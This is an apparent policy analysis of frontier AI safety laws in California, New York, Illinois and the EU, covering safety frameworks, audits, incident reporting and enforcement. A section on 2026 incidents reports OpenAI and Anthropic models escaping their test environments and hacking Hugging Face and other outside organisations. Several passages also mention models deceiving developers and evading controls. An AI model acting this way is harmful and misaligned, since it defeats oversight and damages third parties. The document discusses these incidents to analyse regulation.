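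**The company rewrites its framework first.** On 28 February it changes its framework to promise outside testing only "where practicable". On 1 March it releases the same model after the same week of testing. If it publishes the new text and a justification by 30 March, it has probably broken no law. The act doesn't require the justification to be a good one, so "our competitors test less" might be enough.

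The model is equally dangerous in both cases, and the public could learn of the new promise four weeks late. The 30-day allowance suggests that the old promise does not stay in force until the company publishes the new one, though the attorney general might argue that it does, because the duty is to comply with a published framework.

The company still faces some scrutiny if it rewrites its framework. Its transparency report, due by the day of release, must summarise how far outsiders were involved, so an attentive reader might notice that the testing was short. The company can't abolish the framework, drop any of the ten subjects or mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. The attorney general doesn't need to show that a false statement affected what consumers bought, which is an advantage over the FTC's powers against deception.

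There is a practical reason not to fix tests and thresholds in the statute. Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy suggests that they go out of date quickly, so a statute that fixed them in 2025 might already be obsolete. In his veto message, Newsom had asked for rules that keep pace with the technology.

However, precise promises become riskier for a company than vague ones. A company that stops testing after three weeks breaks a promise to test for four, but it could hardly break a promise of "appropriate" testing. The deleted audit requirement would have reduced this problem, because auditors would have had to report passages too unclear to check.

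In California, the Seoul promise to halt is therefore enforceable only if a company puts it in its statutory framework, and only until the company takes it out. The act doesn't require any company to halt a dangerous model, only to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy. Nothing in the act seems to prevent a company from keeping its statutory framework modest and publishing more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy, which the duty to comply wouldn't cover.

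Anthropic told legislators in 2025 that without SB 53, companies might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". The law requires disclosure but lets companies choose most of their safety measures, so Anthropic could still drop its promise to pause.

### The complaint against OpenAI

The first well-documented dispute under the act was about the meaning of a framework. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first released model that the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability.

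Five days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul frameworks, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

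OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company had tried to clarify in the model's safety report that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, Fortune reported.

OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but it wrote the rule and then explained it in a safety report released with the model the rule was supposed to govern. The act doesn't require courts to defer to the company's reading. Good faith can excuse a false statement if the statement was also reasonable, but the act has no such exception for failing to comply with the framework. If a court treated the clarification as a material change, OpenAI would have had to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days, and a passage in the safety report might not be enough.

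A court may never decide this, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The Midas Project, which had supported the bill, cannot. The attorney general does not appear to have sued OpenAI or any other developer under the act so far, so nobody yet knows how strictly California will interpret a company's promises. This doesn't show that he has ignored the complaint, since an investigation could go on for a long time without becoming public.

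Even without a lawsuit, the dispute shows that the act has given the Midas Project a way to accuse a company of a violation that carries a penalty. A year earlier, in 2025, its grades for the Seoul frameworks could only embarrass a company.

### The hacks that the law didn't cover

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI admitted that one of its models had escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that Claude models had also escaped their test environments and got into three outside organisations. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the OpenAI hack and that Wiener considers this a mistake.

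The gap comes from the definitions, which count loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it affects more than 50 people or exceeds $1 billion. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, but a company could argue that its model exploited a technical weakness without deceiving anyone. The July version of the bill covered loss of control that damaged property, including intangible property, so it might have applied to the hack, but legislators had dropped that wording by September.

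In August, OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent their developer's own security controls.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI had opposed. Engadget dates the opposition to 2024, when the bill under debate was SB 1047. The committee's list from September 2025 includes Anthropic as the only large AI developer among the supporters, and doesn't include OpenAI or Meta as a supporter or an opponent. Both may still have lobbied on the bill in private or through trade groups. Broadband Breakfast mentions that OpenAI had concerns about SB 53.

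OpenAI's request is some evidence for the ratchet hypothesis, because a company subject to a new law asked for more regulation. But the pledges of 2023 and 2024 had little influence on the request. The hacks made stricter rules more likely regardless of what companies did, so OpenAI had good reason to propose rules it could accept. It also hoped that state laws could become the basis for a national standard, which would spare it from following many different ones.

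California's officials still have to implement much of the act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that their choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The state's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It can't change them itself, as the July version of the bill would have allowed the attorney general to do.

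### Outside checks after SB 53

In February 2026, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law but predicted that audit provisions could return under California's next governor. The state has also taken up outside verification in two separate bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, both introduced in 2025. AB 1405 was already before the legislature when the Assembly committee debated the audit duty, and it had met the same objection that there were too few qualified auditors.

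As introduced, SB 813 would have allowed private bodies approved by the attorney general to certify AI developers that volunteered, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow independence rules. These designs could help create the auditing industry that SB 53's drafters had been waiting for, but neither bill would have required frontier developers to hire an auditor.

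## New York, Illinois and the state bills that failed

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, a month before Wiener added transparency rules to SB 53, so New York's legislators weren't copying California. Their bill was stricter than the law California later enacted, but Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote it using California's milder text. Illinois adopted much of the rewritten version in July 2026 and added an outside audit requirement that New York and California had both dropped.

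### What New York dropped before the vote

Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) quotes a memo in which Bores asked AI developers to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. By the June vote, the bill no longer included the third-party review or the protection for employees.

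An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill would have required a demanding audit. A large developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, starting as soon as the law took effect. The auditor would have had access to unredacted documents, listed any breaches of the act, and judged whether the executives in charge of compliance had enough power to do their job. The company would then have had to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

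The same version of the bill required each company to write its safety protocol precisely enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. Legislators deleted this requirement along with the audit.

The deleted whistleblower section covered contractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees, and protected them even if the company had broken no law. According to MultiState, Bores said that New York's general labour law already covered most or all of this conduct. If he is right, the loss of this section was small, unlike the loss of the audit.

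### From the June bill to the December deal

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version that both chambers passed, still barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model committing crimes without meaningful human intervention. Developers also had to put appropriate safeguards in place before release. The attorney general could seek fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, or ask a court for an injunction.

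The injunction was potentially more important than the fines because it would have let a court stop a release, much as companies had promised in Seoul to halt dangerous models themselves. SB 1047 had contained a similar ban. Legislatures in two large states had therefore voted for a legal duty resembling that promise, but whether it became law depended on each state's governor.

Technology companies lobbied against the bill. In its *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025), the trade group NetChoice asked Hochul to veto it, arguing among other things that requiring companies to describe how they reduce the risk of critical harm compels speech and so raises First Amendment problems. That objection applies to disclosure rules as much as to the ban on risky releases, so a governor who fully accepted it would have had trouble signing even California's law.

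Hochul took a middle course that New York's procedure makes unusually easy. A governor there can agree to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that changes the first. According to MultiState, she reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless its whole text was replaced with California's law. Bores negotiated a compromise that used much of the Californian text but kept several of New York's provisions.

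Governor Hochul signed the June bill on 19 December 2025 and set out the deal in a memorandum. She complained that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The deal included a new state office to receive reports and a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. It also let a developer explain the limits of its knowledge when an incident involved a model someone else had modified. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, read this last part as an attempt to soften companies' liability.

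Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The final text mostly follows the deal but leaves out the sentence about the limits of a developer's knowledge. A developer can still argue in its defence that someone else was responsible for the harm.

Gounardes celebrated in December with a press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), which called the act "a new floor for AI safety" and said it passed despite millions of dollars in industry lobbying. As a sponsor, he had reason to praise the act, but he had already agreed to an amendment that removed the bill's strongest rule.

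### What was left, and what was new

The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains no ban on releasing dangerous models and no general duty to put safeguards in place. The penalty section no longer provides for an injunction, though the act does not affect remedies under other laws. The maximum fines fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

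Two of the smaller rules dropped from the June bill also affect what outsiders can check. One would have required a developer to record its safety tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. The other would have let state officials demand to see the safety protocol with almost nothing blacked out.

The June bill also covered some distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of a larger one. The final act doesn't mention them, and it adopts California's revenue test. A start-up that had spent $200 million on training but earned very little would have had all the duties in the June bill. Under the final act, it only has to publish a basic report on each new model and report incidents. As in California, the main penalty clause doesn't apply to a developer with so little revenue.

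New York did keep its faster deadline. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. In practice, a company whose models are available in both states will have to meet the shorter deadline.

However, Hochul's amendment greatly reduced what companies have to report. Under the June bill, a reportable incident could be a model acting without a user's request, a theft of model weights, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, provided that it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The final act, adopted a few months before the hacks, uses California's list, on which theft and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The June wording would plausibly have required OpenAI to report that its model broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. Under the final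 wording, OpenAI could make the same argument against reporting it as in California.

In return, the state got an office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Large developers pay for the office in proportionate shares. It can write rules to implement the act and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so New York could tighten its disclosure duties without a new statute. That power probably does not allow the office to order audits or ban a model.

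Large developers also have to register. The act forbids them to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and the office has no stated power to refuse one because a model is unsafe, so registration is weaker than a licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, while a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day.

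New York's findings are useful evidence about the pledges, but weaker than they first appear. One repeats California's finding about companies' voluntary frameworks, with "reporting" changed to "information" in one place and "disclosures" in another. The June bill had no findings, so New York's legislators had voted for compulsory safety protocols without citing what companies already did. The reference to voluntary practice came in with the Californian text, so counting the two states as independent cases of legislators copying companies would be double counting.

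### Getting ready for 1 January 2027

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53. The state has named the new office DIGIT, short for the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Hochul announced its first full-time hire on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the act takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

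In November, DIGIT opened an online portal where large developers must register by 1 January, and on 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Department of Financial Services has also issued guidance that sets quarterly deadlines for companies' confidential summaries of risks from models they use internally. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have to register, but reports that a state spokesperson declined to say how the state would act against companies that don't.

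Hochul also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, where more than 80 scientists will test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The centre gives New York a kind of outside check without an audit duty. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. This makes it a weaker check than an audit under the deleted section, in which the auditor would have seen the unredacted files.

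### Illinois puts the audit back

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Airia (2026), a company that sells AI governance software.

Most of the Illinois act comes from the California and New York laws. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow theirs, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) shows, so the full duties again fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue and a model trained with over 10^26 operations. Where the two laws differ, Illinois tended to choose the stricter rule. It has New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports and higher fines for repeat violations. It also protects whistleblowers, as California does, and requires confidential channels for employees to raise concerns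 inside the company. But it bars cities and counties from regulating AI themselves.

Every year from 1 January 2028, Illinois's act requires large developers to hire an independent third party to check their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a significant new obligation "with no analog in California or New York law". The duty to publish a safety framework starts on the same day, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), while most of the act's other provisions start a year earlier. The act also regulates the auditor's access, the reporting of results, how long companies must keep them and what they must publish (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

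Law firms describe this duty differently, which could mislead readers. DLA Piper (2026) refers to audits of AI models, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) refers to safety audits. Latham & Watkins and Wilson Sonsini both describe a narrower audit of the developer's compliance. A compliance auditor checks whether the company did the tests it was obliged to do, not whether the model is safe, so a company with a modest framework could pass the audit even if its model were dangerous.

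The invented developer in the California example promised four weeks of outside testing and allowed one. An Illinois auditor with proper access should catch that. If the developer had first rewritten its framework to promise testing "where practicable", the auditor might find nothing wrong. Because the audit is annual, even a clear breach could come to light many months after the release. The audit is still an improvement on California, where somebody outside the company has to notice the breach from public documents and then persuade the attorney general to act.

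### Did Illinois go beyond what companies already did?

The audit requirement went further than the companies' voluntary commitments. In Seoul, the companies promised only to explain "how, if at all" outsiders checked their work. Anthropic's policy required an outside review of its risk reports in limited circumstances, but not a yearly check on whether the company had followed all of its rules. New York's 72-hour deadline was an earlier and smaller step beyond the voluntary commitments, because it only set a time limit on a kind of disclosure that companies had already accepted in principle. The audit gives an outsider access that most of them had never offered.

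Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a move from transparency to verification. This fits the third stage of the ratchet hypothesis, which predicts that a duty to publish will grow into a duty to let someone check. It is harder to reconcile with the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, in which voluntary programmes made officials less inclined to seek much stricter rules. Illinois legislators knew that most leading developers already published frameworks, yet hardly any legislators voted against going further. However, the effect in those experiments was strongest when every company took part, and several Seoul signatories never published a framework.

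The votes are weak evidence of what the companies wanted. A developer that already had to comply in California and New York would have had to do little more to comply with most of the Illinois act, and could have objected only to the audit. The start date may also have made the audit easier to accept, since it gave companies and would-be auditors almost 18 months to prepare. California's deleted audit requirement would have started in 2030.

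Less than three months after Pritzker signed the Illinois law, six of the largest developers agreed to third-party auditors in the White House accord of September 2026. This reversed the usual order, since the binding duty came before the joint promise. The law may have made the promise easier to make, because the companies would soon need auditors anyway. But the summer's hacking incidents also gave them a reason to agree, and the timing doesn't show how much each mattered.

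Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the act. The audit requirement does not take effect until 2028, and Illinois could amend it or Congress could override it before then.

The ban on dangerous releases has had much less success than the audit requirement. California's governor vetoed it, and New York's governor had it removed in negotiations. DLA Piper finds the three enacted laws very similar in scope and substance apart from the audit, so the promise to halt appears not to have become law in Illinois either.

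### Utah, Michigan and Massachusetts

Among Republican-controlled states, Utah came closest to passing one of these laws. HB 286, introduced by a Republican legislator, would have required large developers to publish safety plans, including plans to protect children. In February 2026 the White House sent a letter opposing the bill as contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The bill died in the state Senate.

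The letter may not have been the only reason the Utah bill failed, since state bills fail for many reasons in a short session. But Illinois's Democratic-controlled legislature passed a stricter bill about three months later. Two cases are very few, but they fit the guess that the president's opposition matters more to legislators from his own party. The White House objected to a state making the rules, so Utah is poor evidence that company promises prevent laws.

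Michigan's HB 4668 and Massachusetts' S 2630 have not become law either. The Michigan bill goes further on verification because it includes a yearly outside audit, as the first versions in New York did. The Michigan and Massachusetts legislatures both finish their two-year terms around the end of 2026, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. In a November 2026 survey, The Paypers listed only California and Illinois as having laws comparable to New York's.

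These failures matter for any estimate of how readily the duties spread. Three states have enacted the duties, all with Democratic governors, and they copied so heavily from one another that their enactments count as fewer than three separate decisions.

New York has no bill for 2027 so far, but Hochul said in September that the state might require kill switches, which Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) describes as emergency mechanisms to isolate or shut down an advanced model that acts out of control. This would revive part of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. In November, Hochul said she would explore more ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws over the coming months, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*.

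The main rules in the three enacted laws are as follows.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations in training | Over 10^26 operations in training | Over 10^26 operations in training |
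| Large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Report on a new model | By the day of release | By the day of release | Before release |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
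| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Employees who work on critical safety risks | None | Yes, with confidential internal channels |
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | None | None; Hochul's amendment removed it | None in the common template |
| Who can seek the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to register | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

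## The European Union: a law first, then a code

The European Union worked in the opposite order from the American states. Its AI Act of 2024 put binding duties on the developers of the most capable models, and experts then wrote a voluntary code that explains how to meet them. Three of the EU's largest governments had wanted a voluntary code instead of binding duties.

### "Mandatory self-regulation"

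The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as a law about particular uses of AI such as hiring and policing. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. That was five weeks before the first White House commitments, so Parliament can't have copied them.

The member states' governments also had to agree. On 18 November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper against putting rules for foundation models in the Act. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that they wanted a code of conduct instead, in line with principles the G7 countries had recently agreed. Companies would publish a technical sheet on each model, with its intended uses and the results of any bias studies. Officials could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches.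 The three governments argued that the risks came from how people apply AI, not from the technology itself.

France, Germany and Italy called their proposal "mandatory self-regulation". Companies could have chosen whether to sign, but the rules would have bound those that did, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that there was also an industrial motive, because governments led by France worried that heavy restrictions would stop Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, two young European developers, from competing.

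The three governments were attempting preemption in the economists' sense, since they offered a voluntary code as a reason not to legislate. But the attempt came from governments, and neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha had signed the White House commitments, so Parliament was being asked to give up a law for promises that nobody had yet made.

Parliament could block the Act, and its negotiators insisted that its text include rules. They reached a provisional deal on foundation models on 7 December, after a 22-hour session. According to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out all stops*, the deal stayed close to a Commission compromise text. All developers would have to meet some basic requirements, with more for developers of high-impact models. The codes that France, Germany and Italy had asked for remained, but they would complement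 the rules rather than replace them.

### The threshold and the four duties

The Act's heavier duties apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market and spread widely through the products built on them. Nobody can measure this risk directly, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

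The American state laws start at 10^26, ten times higher. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from CSIS, another Washington think tank, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that three models had passed 10^26 by May 2026 and about fifteen more were between the two thresholds. Both counts are probably too low, because developers rarely disclose how much computation they used.

The threshold may soon cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the chapter's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier for companies to contest the presumption.

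Article 55 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives the developers of these models four duties:

1. Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming).
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
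4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The first and last of these closely match two White House pledges, on red-teaming and on guarding model weights. There is little other sign that the pledges shaped the Act. CSIS points out that the computation threshold in Biden's executive order became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. The White House said the order built on the pledges, but they contained no computation threshold, so that part of the order can't have come from them.

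The duties are also general. Article 55 doesn't specify which tests a company must run, how much risk is too much, or how many days it has to report an incident. CSIS explains that legislators left these details to a code of practice because the technology was so new.

### What a company gets for signing

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code over nine months. They held three rounds of consultation and reviewed more than 1,600 written submissions, according to the European Commission. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the final version came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is for developers of models with systemic risk.

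Signing the code is optional, and a company can withdraw at any time. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the benefits of signing as mostly practical. Officials will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, so signatories don't have to persuade them that some other method satisfies Article 55. The AI Office said it would treat signatories that couldn't follow the whole code immediately as acting in good faith. A company may opt out of a chapter but then loses these benefits for the duties that chapter covers.

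Until a harmonised European standard exists, companies may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but signing it doesn't guarantee that they comply. Only a company that follows a harmonised standard gets a formal presumption of conformity, so the code offers weaker protection.

A company that doesn't sign has the same four duties and must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the code, so even a company that rejects the code may have to go through it measure by measure. The Commission also warns that companies outside the code may get more requests for information and for access to their models.

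### What the safety chapter asks for

Signatories must write a safety framework, as the Seoul signatories had promised to do. For each major risk, the framework must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the company's models haven't reached. Every company must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. It must review the framework at least once a year and record any departures from it.

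The company then decides whether a model's risks are acceptable under its own criteria, with a safety margin for errors such as tests that understate what the model can do. It may develop, sell or use the model only if they are. Otherwise it must first take appropriate measures, such as delaying, restricting or recalling the model, adding safeguards and assessing the risks again.

This is a more detailed version of the Seoul promise to halt, and it has the same weakness, because the company still defines what is acceptable. But the company must now justify its definition to a regulator. By the day of release, it must give the AI Office a Model Report with its reasons for going ahead, the conditions that would invalidate those reasons, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business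 days late if it sends a shorter one without delay.

The EU code would place stricter requirements on the invented developer from California, which had promised four weeks of outside testing, wanted to release its model after one, and rewrote its framework the day before the release. Under the code, it would have to give the AI Office the new text within five business days, with a changelog explaining why it made the change. The framework would also have to remain "state-of-the-art", so officials could object to the new wording itself. California's act has no such minimum standard.

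But the public may learn less in the EU than in California. Signatories must publish only summaries of their framework and Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. California and New York require every large developer to publish its framework. The American laws rely mainly on journalists, researchers and rivals to spot problems, while the EU relies mainly on officials who see the unredacted documents.

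The code's security requirements are much more specific than the White House commitments, in which companies only promised to guard their weights. Signatories must plan for attacks by insiders and by an outside group roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

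#### Outside evaluators

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions. A company can skip the outside test if it has shown that the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. In both cases, it must justify this in the Model Report.

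Companies could use the first exception often, because they may compare a new model with any model released before July 2025, even one that never went through the code's risk assessment. The company must know the older model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The second exception should matter less as more evaluators enter the market, though companies will have little reason to help them do so.

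CSIS describes a heated dispute over this measure during drafting. Companies objected that it went beyond the Act. Their objection had some merit, because Article 55 lets a company do all its own evaluations. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on reducing technical risks, answered that companies should not "grade their own homework".

Unlike the compliance audit in Illinois, this measure puts the model itself to the test.

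After release, signatories must give outside researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They must not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules on responsible disclosure, and they normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

#### Incident reports

The time limit for a first report depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
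- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The code allows more time to report a death than New York's 72 hours, but it covers many more incidents. Its second category expressly includes cyberattacks and requires no physical harm. OpenAI has signed the code, so it would plausibly have had five days to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which fell outside California's act. The company could argue that the code doesn't apply to a model it hasn't yet put on the European market, although the incident rules are meant to cover a model's whole life, including its development.

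### How far this was already normal practice

The drafters built on existing practice. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that the second draft already contained the core elements of the companies' own safety policies. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes the same comparison for the final version, and likens the Model Report to the model cards that companies publish with new models.

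The most systematic comparison is *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by Stelling, Yang and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. For each measure in a draft of the safety chapter, it collects relevant passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies. CSIS sums up the result as a great deal of alignment.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded instead that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". Both conclusions can be right, because Stelling and colleagues looked for passages in *any* company's documents. If one company describes its threat modelling well and another its security, both measures have a precedent, even if neither company does both. Stelling and colleagues also warn that their study doesn't assess legal compliance.

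*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria for good risk management, which are not the same as the code's measures. The best framework scored 34% and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The Future of Life Institute also reported in December 2025 that companies were still below the code's standard on basic matters such as independent oversight and measurable thresholds. The code calls for internal assurance and, where appropriate, external assurance, but at least two of the frameworks compared in the institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) didn't mention any internal or external audit function.

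The code therefore copied the general form of the companies' documents, but its commitments went well beyond what most of the companies already did. It demanded more than California's SB 53, probably because it didn't need a legislature's vote and companies were free to refuse it.

### Who signed

By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Aleph Alpha, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. France and its allies had wanted to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha from binding rules, but both companies accepted a code based on those rules. Many of the other signatories are small firms to which the safety chapter probably doesn't apply.

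Only eight of the twenty Seoul signatories signed the code in full, and none of the three Chinese companies did. Some of the companies that didn't sign may have no model above the threshold on the EU market, so their absence isn't necessarily a refusal.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions an overreach. It must now show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. This is a surprising choice for anyone who expects safety rules to be the part that companies resist most. xAI evidently thought the copyright chapter would cost it more.

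Meta refused to sign at all. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures far beyond the scope of the Act. The dispute over outside evaluators shows that the complaint about scope had some basis. But a code that only repeated Article 55 would have given companies no guidance on how to comply, and Meta remained free to propose another way to do so. Its refusal also counts against AI Frontiers' claim that the incentive to sign such codes is overwhelming.

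Neither refusal removed a legal duty. Meta is in the same position as Twitter after it left the disinformation code. Meta has also kept publishing frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists it and xAI among five companies that were issuing and updating frameworks as deadlines in Europe and the United States approached, and describes these frameworks as having "weak teeth".

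Mistral missed the Seoul deadline, and by mid-2026 it still hadn't published a full framework. As a signatory of the code, it must give one to the AI Office if it has a model with systemic risk. The code doesn't require it to publish the whole document, so Mistral could be meeting that commitment without having kept its Seoul promise.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission couldn't enforce them. Its enforcement powers over newer models began on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These include o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the three models that the chapter's drafters gave as examples of what the rules were for.

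The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. California's and New York's acts contain no such power.

Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. A developer with annual revenue of $5 billion could be fined up to $150 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also fine a company for ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the company made under a code of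 practice.

The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so it is too early to tell how strict it will be. A case begins with requests for information, and the Act requires officials to protect companies' trade secrets, so much of the early work may not be public. Even a company that openly ignored the rules in August would probably not be fined before the end of the year.

Staffing could be a longer-lasting problem. The people who drafted the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, with 200 working on the Act overall, and urged the Commission to pay more and recruit faster. They also complained that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. *From Code to Compliance*, by the European think tank interface, concludes that the code's success will depend on the political will and the capacity to enforce it.

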